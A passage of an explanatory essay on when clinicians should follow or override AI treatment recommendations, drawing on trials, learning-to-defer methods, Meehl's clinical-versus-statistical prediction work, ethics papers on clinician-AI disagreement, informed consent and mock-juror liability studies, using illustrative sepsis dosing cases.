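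In a 2025 trial of treatment decisions with 92 doctors, Goh and colleagues similarly found that doctors with a chatbot scored about as well as the chatbot alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* also found no significant difference between the two, but its estimate was uncertain enough that either could be much better. Results were more mixed in a review of 52 clinical studies. Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors* reports that clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone, but fewer than half of the teams beat both the clinician and the AI.

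The essay's rule is therefore too strong to hold in general. When people who are less accurate than an AI are free to override it, the final decisions are often less accurate than the AI's own, but a better way of working together can remove most of the loss. If doctor and AI together only match the AI, though, that is a weak defence of the override, because the doctor's extra time must then be justified by something the test left out, such as examining the patient.

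### A trial in Kenyan clinics

A large randomised trial with real patients took place in Kenya, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma do much of the work of primary care doctors. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 of these officers, at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, to work with or without a tool built on GPT-4o. The tool read each patient's record as the officer filled it in, then showed advice with a green, yellow or red signal, where red meant a critical concern. Officers could follow, change or ignore the advice.

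The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible. Officers with the tool wrote better notes and were more likely to record an appropriate treatment plan. Ranji cites this trial as an example of improved process without improved outcomes.

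No group of patients received the AI's advice without a clinician, so the trial can't say whether AI alone would have done better. It does show how officers used their freedom to override. A panel of experienced Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with red alerts:

| Panel's rating of the AI's output | Share |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% |
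| Neutral | 4.0% |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% |

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of their decisions clinically unjustified.

That last figure covers every decision about a red alert, including decisions to follow the advice, so it isn't an error rate for overrides and is weaker support for Emanuel than it seems. Officers ignored the advice completely in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the 716 unjustified decisions came from officers who had followed some or all of it. One plausible explanation is that the panel disapproved when an officer took only part of good advice. But the paper doesn't define "justified" any further, and the panel had just rated the AI's advice, so it may have judged the officers against that advice.

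Advice in the 91.8% rated safe or mostly safe could be appropriate and still worse than what the officer had planned. The review is therefore good evidence that officers often passed over acceptable advice on serious alerts, but weak evidence that their patients were worse off for it.

Clinicians here most often follow the advice in part, as American intensive care clinicians did with the rebuilt AI Clinician. A hospital that forbids overrides would have to say whether giving half the recommended dose counts as one.

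### Limiting the override to some recommendations

A hospital can use different rules for different recommendations. In the earlier calculation, 5% of the advice is unsafe, and doctors stop 83% of unsafe and 29% of safe recommendations. Suppose four of the five unsafe recommendations in every 100 are extreme doses, but only two of the 95 safe ones are. As before, H is the harm avoided by stopping an unsafe recommendation, and B is the benefit lost by stopping a safe one.

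| Recommendations doctors may veto | Unsafe stopped | Safe stopped | Veto pays if H ÷ B is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 4.2 | 27.6 | 6.6 |
| The 6 extreme doses only | 3.3 | 0.6 | 0.17 |
| The other 94 only | 0.8 | 27.0 | 32 |

At the earlier ratio of ten, letting doctors veto any recommendation saves about 0.3 lives per 100 recommendations, while letting them veto only extreme doses saves about 0.65, because they block less good advice about ordinary doses.

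Doctors would probably stop safe and unsafe extreme doses more often than these rates suggest. Even if they stopped both safe ones, the limited veto would still save more than 0.6 lives. This estimate is weakest in assuming that safe extreme doses are worth no more than other safe advice. They could include the system's most valuable discoveries, which a doctor with a veto would probably block.

Some insulin systems already work within limits of this kind. According to the Hindustan Times, American regulators cleared one called UpDoc in 2025. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and UpDoc gives patients doses within them. It can also withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help. For sepsis, a hospital could let the system adjust noradrenaline within a range around the doctor's plan and require the doctor's agreement outside it. The woman's eightfold dose would need that agreement,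 while a move from 0.09 to 0.12 micrograms might not. This would make sense only if a trial had tested the system together with its limits and shown that it worked.

### Letting a model assign each case

Limits on the dose depend only on what the AI recommends. A more ambitious method, learning to defer, uses a model to estimate whether the AI or the clinician is more likely to be right about each patient, and assigns the decision accordingly. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* traces the method to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018, and to Mozannar and Sontag, who in 2020 treated producing the AI's answers and assigning cases as one problem. Training can then focus on the cases the AI will decide.

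In simplified form, training looks for the AI and the assignment rule that make this quantity as small as possible:

L = average of { [1 − r(x)] × ℓ(m(x), y) + r(x) × [ℓ(h, y) + c] }

Here x is the patient's record, m(x) is the AI's answer, h is the clinician's and y is the right answer. The loss ℓ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The rule r(x) is 0 if the AI decides and 1 if the clinician does, and c is the cost of the clinician's time, on the same scale as an error. For a given AI, the best rule sends a patient to the clinician when:

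P(clinician right | x) − P(AI right | x) > c

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the AI is right for 90 of 100 patients and clinicians for 80, and that the AI does worse when a patient's fluid records are incomplete:

| Fluid records | Patients | AI right | Clinician right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 80 | 76 | 63 | AI |
| Incomplete | 20 | 14 | 17 | Clinician |

If we give no weight to the clinician's time (c = 0), the rule sends only the 20 patients with incomplete records to clinicians, who decide 17 of those cases correctly. The AI gets 76 of the other patients right, for a total of 93, three more than if it decided every case. Clinicians are right 85% of the time when records are incomplete and the AI 70%, a difference of 0.15. If c were 0.2, it would exceed that difference, and the rule would assign those patients to the AI as well.

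*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes learning to defer from simply abstaining when the AI's confidence is low. The difference matters when a case is hard for both the AI and doctors. If the AI is right for 60% of very old patients with failing kidneys and doctors are right for 50%, these patients would go to the doctors under a low-confidence rule but stay with the more accurate AI under learning to defer.

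Google DeepMind's CoDoC, published in 2023, is the best-known early medical example. It left an existing AI unchanged and learned from past results when to accept the AI's reading of a scan and when to pass the scan to clinicians. In a test on old British mammograms, for which the researchers already knew who had cancer, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual process of two readers, without missing more cancers.

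Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard proposes a simpler scheme, in which the AI reads the scans it is confident about and clinicians read the rest, with AI help only when they are unsure. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that in his group's study of 227 radiologists, the AI alone outperformed 78% of them on one measure, yet giving radiologists its output didn't improve their accuracy on average because they gave it too little weight. This finding fits Emanuel's argument better than his exception for radiology does. Rajpurkar's scheme would prevent doctors from overruling the AI's correct answers when it is confident, but no clinician would be checking those scans for its mistakes.

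### What routing needs, and when it fails

A hospital first needs a record of the right answers and of what both the AI and the clinicians would have decided. In the example, the difference between 17 and 14 correct answers out of 20 could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 15 percentage points, the hospital would need about 120 patients with incomplete records whom both had judged. It can collect such cases for mammograms. For sepsis doses, nobody knows the right answer, and estimating it from old records has all the problems of off-policy evaluation, including confounders such as unrecorded frailty. The hospital could use expert ratings instead of outcomes, but the model would then learn whose choices the experts prefer.

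*Too Much of the Same* (2026), on how learning to defer can replace an algorithm's bias with a human one, cites a 2026 paper on deferral under hidden confounding. But no method can recover a fact that left no trace in the data, so a hospital would still need a trial of the routing rule on new patients.

A rule that routes cases to either the AI or a clinician also requires clinicians similar to those in its training data. A rule trained on specialists' daytime decisions may send a patient to a tired trainee at four in the morning. Estimating each doctor's accuracy separately would help, but most doctors will have judged too few cases. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses that shortage, and *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts whose performance changes over time. Routing could itself cause such a change, since doctors who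 see only the cases routed to them may lose their skill with the others.

Faulty data can make both the AI and the router err. If the woman's blood pressure sensor is mounted too high, the AI recommends too much noradrenaline, and the router, which uses the same falsely low reading, may class her as a patient for whom the AI does well. The doctor's knowledge of the sensor isn't in x, so it can't affect who decides. A hospital could let clinicians take back any case by naming a fact that the system lacks. But this would require someone to be at the bedside checking the sensor, even after the router had assigned the patient to the AI.

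## Responding to a recommendation at the bedside

Most hospitals leave the final decision to the clinician, so the doctor treating the 84-year-old woman has to judge whether her case is an exception to the system's usual accuracy. Psychologists were giving advice about exceptions long before clinicians used AI.

### The broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting what will happen to a person. A clinician can form a judgement from everything known about the person, or a clerk can put a few facts into a formula. *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a set of extracts from the book, includes a typical comparison. A clerk predicted the grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota from their high school rank and an aptitude test. Counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, predicted the same grades from those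 two numbers plus several other tests, an eight-page form and an interview. The extra information gave them no significant advantage.

Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing clinicians' predictions with a formula's, depending on how strictly he chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. He was cautious about this result because many of the studies gave little information about the clinicians' skill, and almost all of them involved predicting reoffending, success in training or recovery from severe mental illness.

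Later research supported Meehl. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. Meehl later wrote that at most 5% of the 136 studies favoured the clinicians. However, researchers could check these predictions against what happened, which nobody can do with a noradrenaline dose.

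Meehl still allowed exceptions, such as when a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema but he has just broken his leg. This exception is sound because fresh fractures are rare, so the formula's data probably contained too few to show their effect. A broken leg also outweighs any prediction based on the man's age and habits, and two people looking at the plaster cast will agree that it is there.

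Most bedside impressions, such as a sense that the woman is frail, are weaker than this. In 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians see too many broken-leg exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones. They suspected that clinicians who overrode formulas more sparingly might do better than the formulas, but nobody had tested this properly.

One study in Meehl's book had already found something similar. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 students, and those who knew the formula's prediction tended to do slightly worse than the formula alone, though the difference was of borderline significance. A few false alarms are enough to produce this result. Suppose there is a fact as decisive as a broken leg for one patient in 100. A doctor who always spots it, but also mistakenly sees such a fact in five of the other 99 patients, overrides the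 system six times and has a good reason only once.

### Defer, overrule or ask another doctor

Ethicists have proposed more general rules for disagreements. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) tests these rules on an imaginary 75-year-old who comes to an emergency department with shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a racing heart. A scan shows a pulmonary embolism, a clot in an artery of the lung. Up to 30% of people with an untreated embolism die, and doctors usually prescribe a blood thinner. But this clot is small and may not need treatment, and the patient has kidney disease and a history of gut bleeding. An AI system that performs about as well as doctors recommends a full dose of blood thinner. The doctor, Parker, would give none and watch the patient closely.

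Parker could defer to the recommendation. Pozzi and colleagues find an argument for this in a 2020 paper by Grote and Berens, who imagine a dermatologist and an AI system disagreeing with equal confidence about a possible skin cancer. Deferring seems reasonable to them because the system probably learned from the opinions of several experts, although they admit it is hard to know how much weight to give an output that nobody can explain. The argument doesn't extend to the AI Clinician, which learned from patients' outcomes rather than experts' opinions. Pozzi and colleagues also object that accuracy is only part of a good decision. Parker's patient has had bad experiences with blood thinners and is worried about bleeding, which the system may be unable to take into account.

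Parker could instead overrule the system. The EU's AI Act and World Health Organization guidance both say that people must be able to do so. That right is worth having, but, as Pozzi and colleagues complain, such rules leave users to work out when an override is necessary. They also point out that overrides can cause harm. At the Alton Towers theme park in 2015, somebody overrode a rollercoaster's computerised safety system, and five people were seriously injured.

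Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose that Parker should ask another doctor. Their "rule of disagreement" requires a second doctor's opinion if an autonomous AI system contradicts the diagnosis of the doctor in charge. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one changes their mind or they see that they need more evidence, but an opaque system can't give reasons or respond to them. Kempt and Nagel compare it to a colleague who gives a contrary diagnosis and dies before explaining it. They argue that the first doctor shouldn't simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record, because the colleague can no longer take responsibility for it.

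Pozzi and colleagues reply that treatment for an embolism may not be able to wait, and that the second doctor might recommend a third treatment. The rule is also hard to apply to doses. Kempt and Nagel want a second doctor only when the AI's opinion is too far from the first doctor's, but they wrote about diagnoses and don't say how large a difference in dose would count. Few hospitals would call a consultant because a doctor planned 0.09 micrograms of noradrenaline and the AI recommended 0.10.

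How much the second doctor helps depends on whether the two doctors make the same mistakes. In the earlier example of 26 disagreements over yes-or-no questions, the AI was right 18 times and the doctor eight times. Suppose a second doctor, who is also right for 80% of patients, settles each disagreement. If q is the share of the first doctor's mistakes that the second one repeats, and the second doctor's errors have no other connection with the AI's, then:

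Disagreements settled correctly = 24 − 16q

If the two doctors' errors are independent, q is 0.2 and the second doctor is right about 21 times, three more than if the hospital always followed the AI. If the second doctor repeats every mistake, the number falls to eight. The second opinion improves on always following the AI only if q is below three-eighths. Doctors trained on the same guidelines probably repeat each other's mistakes most often when the better treatment goes against those guidelines. A second opinion may therefore help least when the AI has found something new.

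### Why the doctor and the system disagree

Pozzi and colleagues think the right response depends on the cause of the disagreement. Parker and the system may have different evidence, since Parker can see how ill the patient looks and the system may rely mainly on the scan. They may have the same evidence but weigh it differently, such as how much the old bleed matters. Their recommendations may also reflect different values. Both plans are cautious, since a full dose guards against a fatal clot and close monitoring avoids the risk of a serious bleed. Further tests might settle a dispute about evidence, but they can't show which danger the patient would rather avoid.

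The case suggests a simpler explanation. Pozzi and colleagues suppose that the system compared this patient with stable, generally healthy patients. This patient has kidney disease and a history of bleeding, so Parker would have reason to doubt the advice before weighing any of the risks.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not adopt a standard protocol for every disagreement, because the causes vary too much and both the clinician and the AI can be wrong. One objection is that clinicians without a protocol will fall back on habit. Pozzi and colleagues criticise official guidance for leaving overrides to the user's discretion, but their own conclusion largely does the same.

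Doctors would probably favour their own judgement out of habit. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the doctor's judgement should prevail when the doctor and a well-tested, accurate algorithm disagree about treatment, and 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should. A hospital could discourage this habit, without prescribing whose judgement to follow, by requiring doctors to ask the same questions in every disagreement.

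### An order of questions

The questions below combine advice from these papers with the evidence about overrides. Nobody has tested whether using them helps doctors make better decisions. They assume that the system has outperformed doctors in a randomised trial, which no sepsis dosing system has done yet. With an unproven system, the default should be the doctor's own plan.

1. What would the doctor do without the system? The doctor should choose a dose before looking at the screen, as Kempt and Nagel's rule also requires. The evidence that this improves the final decision is mixed, but without it nobody can tell whether there is a disagreement. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* points out that doctors ask colleagues for an opinion when they are in doubt, whereas an algorithm gives one on every case before anyone asks. The hospital may therefore have to hide the recommendation until the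 doctor has entered a plan.

2. Are the inputs correct, and did the trial include patients like this one? Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I’m afraid I can’t let you do that, Doctor*, distinguish real disagreements from simple errors. In one of their examples, a doctor copies a patient's treatment history wrongly. In another, a system misreads images and reports late-stage cancer in a patient who feels well. Finding the error settles such cases. Starke, Drogt and Jongsma, in *Computer Says: I Don't Know?*, suggest that systems should point out missing data and the limits of their own scope, which would save the doctor some of the searching.

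3. What does the doctor know that the system doesn't? The doctor should be able to name a fact that a colleague could confirm and that would change the dose. Meehl's broken leg is the main support for this question, and Lange's conditions for withholding deference include a similar one. The missing fact can also support the system's advice.

4. How bad would each mistake be, and could anyone reverse it? The break-even calculation for a veto depends on how much harm an unsafe dose does compared with the benefit of a good one. Noradrenaline wears off within minutes of a nurse turning it down, while fluid in the lungs can take days to clear. Some harm from noradrenaline lasts much longer than the drug, such as the loss of a finger.

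5. Would a quick test or a short trial of treatment help? Pozzi and colleagues suggest gathering more evidence, repeating a test or adjusting a dose. A short trial can show whether the patient tolerates a dose, but not whether it makes her more likely to be alive in three months.

6. Is there time to ask a colleague? The colleague should examine the patient and choose a dose before hearing either plan. This makes the second opinion more independent, though it can't remove mistakes that come from shared training.

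7. Should the doctor follow, modify or override the advice? If the earlier questions have turned up nothing against it, the doctor follows it, unless the dose is so extreme that a fault is the likelier explanation. If they have turned up a fact, the doctor changes the dose by as much as that fact justifies. In either case, the doctor decides when to look again and what would count as a bad sign.

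The list could do harm if doctors treated every question as another chance to object. A hospital could test for this in a simulation by giving the list to half its doctors and comparing how much good and bad advice each group rejected. The simulation would need cases with known answers.

### A recommendation to follow

Suppose the doctor treating the 29-year-old man with a flesh-eating infection plans to give him 250 ml of fluid over the next hour and leave his noradrenaline dose unchanged. The system recommends no fluid and slightly more noradrenaline. A large trial, which included many adults his age with severe infections, has shown that patients live longer when doctors follow this system.

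The doctor checks the blood pressure sensor and the fluid chart, and both are correct. The man is already overloaded with fluid, and surgeons are about to operate and will probably give him more. The system has no record of the operation, but the operation is a good reason to follow its advice and hold fluid back now.

Wrongly withholding fluid is easier to correct than wrongly giving it. If the patient does need fluid, the doctor can still give it an hour later, and the noradrenaline should support his blood pressure until then. Another 250 ml that he doesn't need may make his breathing worse, and nobody can remove it quickly.

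A nurse can also do a simple test if the infection isn't in his legs. Raising them for a minute sends roughly 300 ml of blood back towards his heart, and lowering them reverses the effect. If an ultrasound scan shows that his heart pumps no more blood with his legs up, extra fluid is unlikely to help him. If it pumps much more, the doctor has a reason to modify the advice and give a little fluid.

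The doctor has only a few minutes before surgery, so instead of calling for a second opinion, they explain the plan to the anaesthetist who is about to take over. The doctor follows the recommendation and asks the anaesthetist to reconsider it if the patient's blood pressure falls. The test gave some independent support for withholding fluid, but the doctor is still relying on the system's track record for the exact noradrenaline dose.

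### A recommendation to override

A system with the same good record recommends 0.75 micrograms of noradrenaline for the 84-year-old, instead of her doctor's 0.09. Her recorded blood pressure of 84/50 comes from a thin tube in an artery, connected to a sensor outside her body that should be level with her heart. Every 10 cm the sensor is too high makes the reading 7 to 8 mmHg too low.

The doctor finds that someone has lowered the bed without moving the sensor, which is now 20 cm too high. The patient's mean pressure is therefore about 76 mmHg rather than 61, so it is already above the guidelines' initial target for her age. A nurse can confirm the error with a spirit level, and correcting it removes the main reason for the dose. Giving 0.75 micrograms when her blood pressure is adequate could raise it dangerously. The doctor overrides the recommendation without waiting for a colleague.

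The doctor must also reconsider the planned 0.09 micrograms of noradrenaline, because that dose was based on the same false reading. The patient may not need the drug at all. Her kidneys are still producing almost no urine, so the doctor has to look for another cause, perhaps with an ultrasound scan of her heart and kidneys. Once a nurse has moved the sensor, the system can calculate a new recommendation from the correct pressure.

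The decision would be harder if the sensor had been in the right place. The doctor would then know of no fact the system had missed, and the only reason for doubt would be that the dose was eight times larger than planned. In the earlier invented figures, most recommendations that extreme came from malfunctions. The doctor could reasonably start the planned 0.09 micrograms, call a senior colleague and ask the technical staff to check the system. If they found no fault and the colleague saw a case for the higher dose, the doctor could raise the dose in steps while watching the patient's heart rhythm and the circulation in her fingers, and stop if either got worse.

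### Why the middle dose can be the worst

A doctor who can't decide between doses of 0.09 and 0.75 may want to choose one in between. Doctors already do something similar with predictions. In *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022), general practitioners were given descriptions of imaginary patients and the output of a real cancer risk calculator. On average, they gave equal weight to their own estimate and the calculator's. This is often sensible for a risk, because both are estimates of the same number.

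Averaging makes less sense when the doctor knows why the estimates differ. The average of the two noradrenaline doses is 0.42 micrograms, nearly five times the dose originally planned. If the sensor is positioned too high, the increase is based only on a reading the doctor knows is false.

A compromise can also be worse when neither plan contains an obvious mistake. Suppose that the woman mainly needs either more fluid or more noradrenaline, and nobody can tell which. The doctor's plan provides more fluid, and the system's provides more noradrenaline. With invented chances of survival, the choice might look like this:

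| Plan | If she mainly needs fluid | If she mainly needs noradrenaline | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's | 80% | 60% | 70% |
| System's | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Halfway | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The halfway plan is never the worst of the three, but it has the lowest average because it gives too little of whichever treatment she needs. If it offered a 75% chance in both situations, it would be the best choice. Which plan is best depends on how the two treatments work together, which the system's record doesn't show.

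Pozzi and colleagues have Parker choose a short course of blood thinner, a compromise between the system's full dose and Parker's plan to give none. They think this decision benefits from both views. It may be a good one, since a short course is a treatment in its own right and has a lower risk of bleeding. But being a compromise is not a reason to choose it. The patient risks a bleed without benefit if the clot is harmless, and a short course may not be enough if it is dangerous.

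Raising the woman's noradrenaline in steps is different from settling on 0.42 micrograms. A doctor who raises it in steps passes through the middle doses but intends to reach the recommended dose unless the woman reacts badly.

### When the doctor and the system agree

A doctor and an AI system can agree and both be wrong, which Rosenbacke, Melhus and McKee call false confirmation. Unlike a disagreement, their agreement gives the doctor no reason to look again. Rosenbacke's doctoral thesis (2025) distinguishes false confirmation from the errors that follow a disagreement, when a doctor either rejects correct advice or gives in to incorrect advice.

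Under Kempt and Nagel's rule, a doctor who agrees with the AI doesn't need to do anything further. Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, object that the two can reach the same answer by coincidence or for different reasons, so the doctor should have to justify relying on agreement too. They argue that the rule should then require another doctor whether or not the first agrees with the AI. They consider this a reason to reject the rule, because it would cancel out the time that AI is supposed to save.

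Asking for another opinion every time the doctor and the AI agree would rarely be worthwhile. In the earlier example of 100 patients, they agree about 74 and are both right about 72 of those, or 97%. A second doctor would have to review all 74 cases to catch at most two mistakes. If the doctor and the AI were both wrong about five patients instead of two, they would agree about 80 and be right about 94% of those. Agreement is therefore good evidence on yes-or-no questions, even when some errors overlap.

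Agreement between a doctor and an AI system is worth much less if one has influenced the other. A doctor who sees the system's dose first may simply adopt it. The doctor can also influence the system. *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports that what clinicians tell a leading AI model can make its decisions better or worse. If a language model has read the doctor's plan in the notes, its agreement is not an independent second opinion. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, says that clinicians may also examine an AI's output less carefully when it matches what they already suspect.

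Checking the inputs is the one step doctors should keep when they agree with the system, because they may both be relying on the same wrong number. If the screen had recommended 0.09 micrograms for the 84-year-old, her doctor would have felt reassured and started the drug, and nobody would have had a reason to check the height of the sensor.

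## Patients' consent and legal responsibility

Whichever dose the doctor gives the 84-year-old woman, they may later have to justify it to her, her family or a court. If they follow the system's advice and give 0.75 micrograms of noradrenaline, they can't explain why it recommended that dose, and if they give 0.09, they have to explain why they rejected the advice of a system with a better record than their own.

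### What a patient has to be told

Patients give informed consent by agreeing to a treatment after a doctor has explained it. Since the UK Supreme Court's 2015 judgment in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board*, doctors in the UK have had to tell patients about reasonable alternatives and any material risk. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably think it significant. Many US states apply a similar test, while others require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would.

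If an AI recommends a high dose of noradrenaline without explaining why, a doctor can still tell the patient what the drug does, that a high dose may damage the heart or the fingers, and that a lower dose is the usual alternative. But the doctor can't say why the high dose should suit this patient better.

On one view, consent requires knowing the reason for a recommendation, which Bjerring and Busch's patient Mary did not. Reasons also give patients a chance to catch mistakes. If a doctor says they are avoiding a drug because of the patient's asthma, a patient who has never had asthma can object. If an opaque AI system made the same assumption, nobody could see it to correct it.

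The philosopher Sam Director examined this problem in a 2025 article, *Does Black Box AI In Medicine Compromise Informed Consent?* Director distinguishes two kinds of consent, according to the University of Richmond's *Can AI Be Your Doctor — and Should It Be?* (2025). In first-order consent, the patient can learn the clinical reasoning behind a diagnosis or treatment. In higher-order consent, the patient may not learn how the AI reached its conclusion but does learn how reliable the AI is. Director argues that higher-order consent is compatible with opaque AI and morally worthwhile.

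This seems right for many decisions, since people often agree to an operation because the surgeon has a good record. But the patient has to hear the right facts about reliability. In the earlier example of yes-or-no questions, the AI was right for 90% of patients overall but for only 69% of those where the doctor disagreed with it. If a doctor who disagreed gave only the first figure, the patient would be misled when consenting. The doctor should also mention the disagreement and say whether anyone has tested the system on patients. For the AI Clinician, an honest doctor would say that nobody knows whether patients live longer when doctors follow it.

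Habli and colleagues add that patients trust clinicians partly because they assume clinicians mean them well, whereas a program has no goodwill. They think a patient could reasonably ask why the clinician followed the program's recommendation. That question is easier to answer than why the program made the recommendation. The woman's doctor could answer that a trial had included patients like her, that the blood pressure sensor was in the right place, and that the doctor had looked for facts the system lacked and found none.

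The woman is too confused to consent. In an emergency, doctors can generally treat such a patient without consent, in her best interests, and explain afterwards. Other patients have time to think, so a hospital could ask people before major surgery whether they would accept drug doses from an AI system if they became critically ill.

### When survival isn't all the patient wants

A patient who knew exactly how the system worked might still not want what it was built to achieve. In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, a doctoral thesis arguing that medicine can use opaque AI responsibly without explanations, Mishra treats a mismatch between the system's values and the patient's as a separate problem for shared decisions from the patient's lack of information.

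Suppose that a trial of a system rewarded only for survival, like the AI Clinician, had also recorded how patients lived afterwards, with these invented results:

| Outcome per 100 patients | System's dose | Doctor's dose |
|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 35 | 45 |
| Survival with severe, lasting disability | 25 | 10 |
| Death | 40 | 45 |

The system's dose saves five more lives, so the advice is correct by the system's own standard. But suppose a full recovery counts as 1, death as 0 and survival with severe disability as v, a number that depends on the patient. The system's dose is then worth 35 + 25v and the doctor's 45 + 10v, so the system's is better only if v is more than two-thirds. A patient who would be glad to live with the disability should have the system's dose, and one who would find it barely better than death should have the doctor's.

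This reason for departing from the advice applies even if the system predicts survival perfectly, because a patient's values can still make the recommendation wrong for her. A misplaced sensor, by contrast, makes it wrong for anyone attached to the sensor. Designers could include disability in the reward, but they would still have to choose one value of v for everyone or ask each patient.

Clinicians are the obvious people to ask patients about their goals. A framework that the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society published in August 2026 makes doctors responsible for decisions that reflect those goals, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. But a doctor who dislikes the AI's advice may attribute their own preferences to the patient. Healthy people also tend to rate life with a disability lower than disabled people do. A doctor who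 overrides the system because of a patient's goals should therefore have evidence of what the patient wants, such as a written statement or a relative's account of what the patient has said.

Patients' values make little difference to most hourly changes in dose, because nearly every patient wants enough blood to reach the kidneys. Their values matter when the system recommends something with a serious lasting risk, or more aggressive treatment than the patient would accept.

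### When a doctor misses what the AI flagged

Moral and legal responsibility don't always coincide. According to Habli and colleagues, people are traditionally held morally accountable for an action only if they controlled it and understood it well enough. A clinician who makes the final choice meets both conditions for that choice, but doesn't control, and often can't understand, how the AI system interprets the data. They conclude that nobody fully meets the conditions for the system's part in the decision, and that developers and safety engineers should share the accountability.

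In a negligence claim, the patient generally has to prove that the doctor failed to act as a reasonably careful doctor would, and that this caused the injury. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that a doctor might be liable either for following wrong AI advice or for disregarding right advice, since there is no settled custom yet. It also cites a September 2026 report that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for England's health service, has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

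With so few real cases, researchers have used mock jurors. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented lawsuits against radiologists. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer and the patient had died. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* dates the study's publication in *NEJM AI* to 22 May, in 2025. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives most of the results for the brain bleed:

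| What jurors learned about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50% |
| The AI also found nothing, and jurors saw how often it misses a bleed | about 33% |
| The AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

The radiologist made the same mistake every time. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 78.7% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the lung cancer, again more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

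Jurors had some reason to be harsher after the AI raised a flag, because a warning is a reason to look again. That reason is weaker if the AI often raises false alarms. If only one flag in ten is real, a radiologist who dismisses a flag will usually be right, and one mistake is little evidence that they were careless. Bettelheim reports that jurors who saw the AI's error rates were less likely to rule against the doctor, so a hospital that measures those rates could protect its doctors as well as its patients.

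Whether the radiologist examined the scan before seeing the AI's flag also mattered. Bernstein and colleagues tested this with 282 mock jurors in a second experiment on the brain bleed case, published in *Nature Health* on 10 March 2026. The preprint, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, describes a 50-year-old in an emergency department. The AI correctly flags the scan, the radiologist sees no bleeding, and the patient receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can make bleeding much worse. Half the jurors read that the radiologist had examined the scan once, after seeing the flag, and the rest read that the radiologist had examined it both before and after.

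Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 53% of participants found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, compared with nearly 75% when the radiologist did not. Forming an opinion first gave the radiologist some legal protection, although the patient was just as badly hurt. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether a second look would also help the doctor's defence when the AI has missed the abnormality.

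### From scans to doses

The harshest verdicts in these experiments went against radiologists who had dismissed a correct warning. A recommended dose differs from a warning in several ways. By the time of the lawsuit, the bleed is known to have been there, but nobody can know whether 0.75 micrograms would have saved the woman. A radiologist can check a warning at little risk by looking again or ordering another scan, but a doctor can't try an eightfold dose as safely. The higher dose would also depart from ordinary practice, unlike acting on a warning.

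Two experiments come closer. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports the first, in which American adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg every three weeks or a nonstandard 4,500 mg. Her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. The participants then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

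Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in the United States and Germany. American juries hear competing experts and decide for themselves. German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often settle the case, so the researchers recruited German doctors as well as the public. These are the average ratings, with higher scores meaning less risk of liability:

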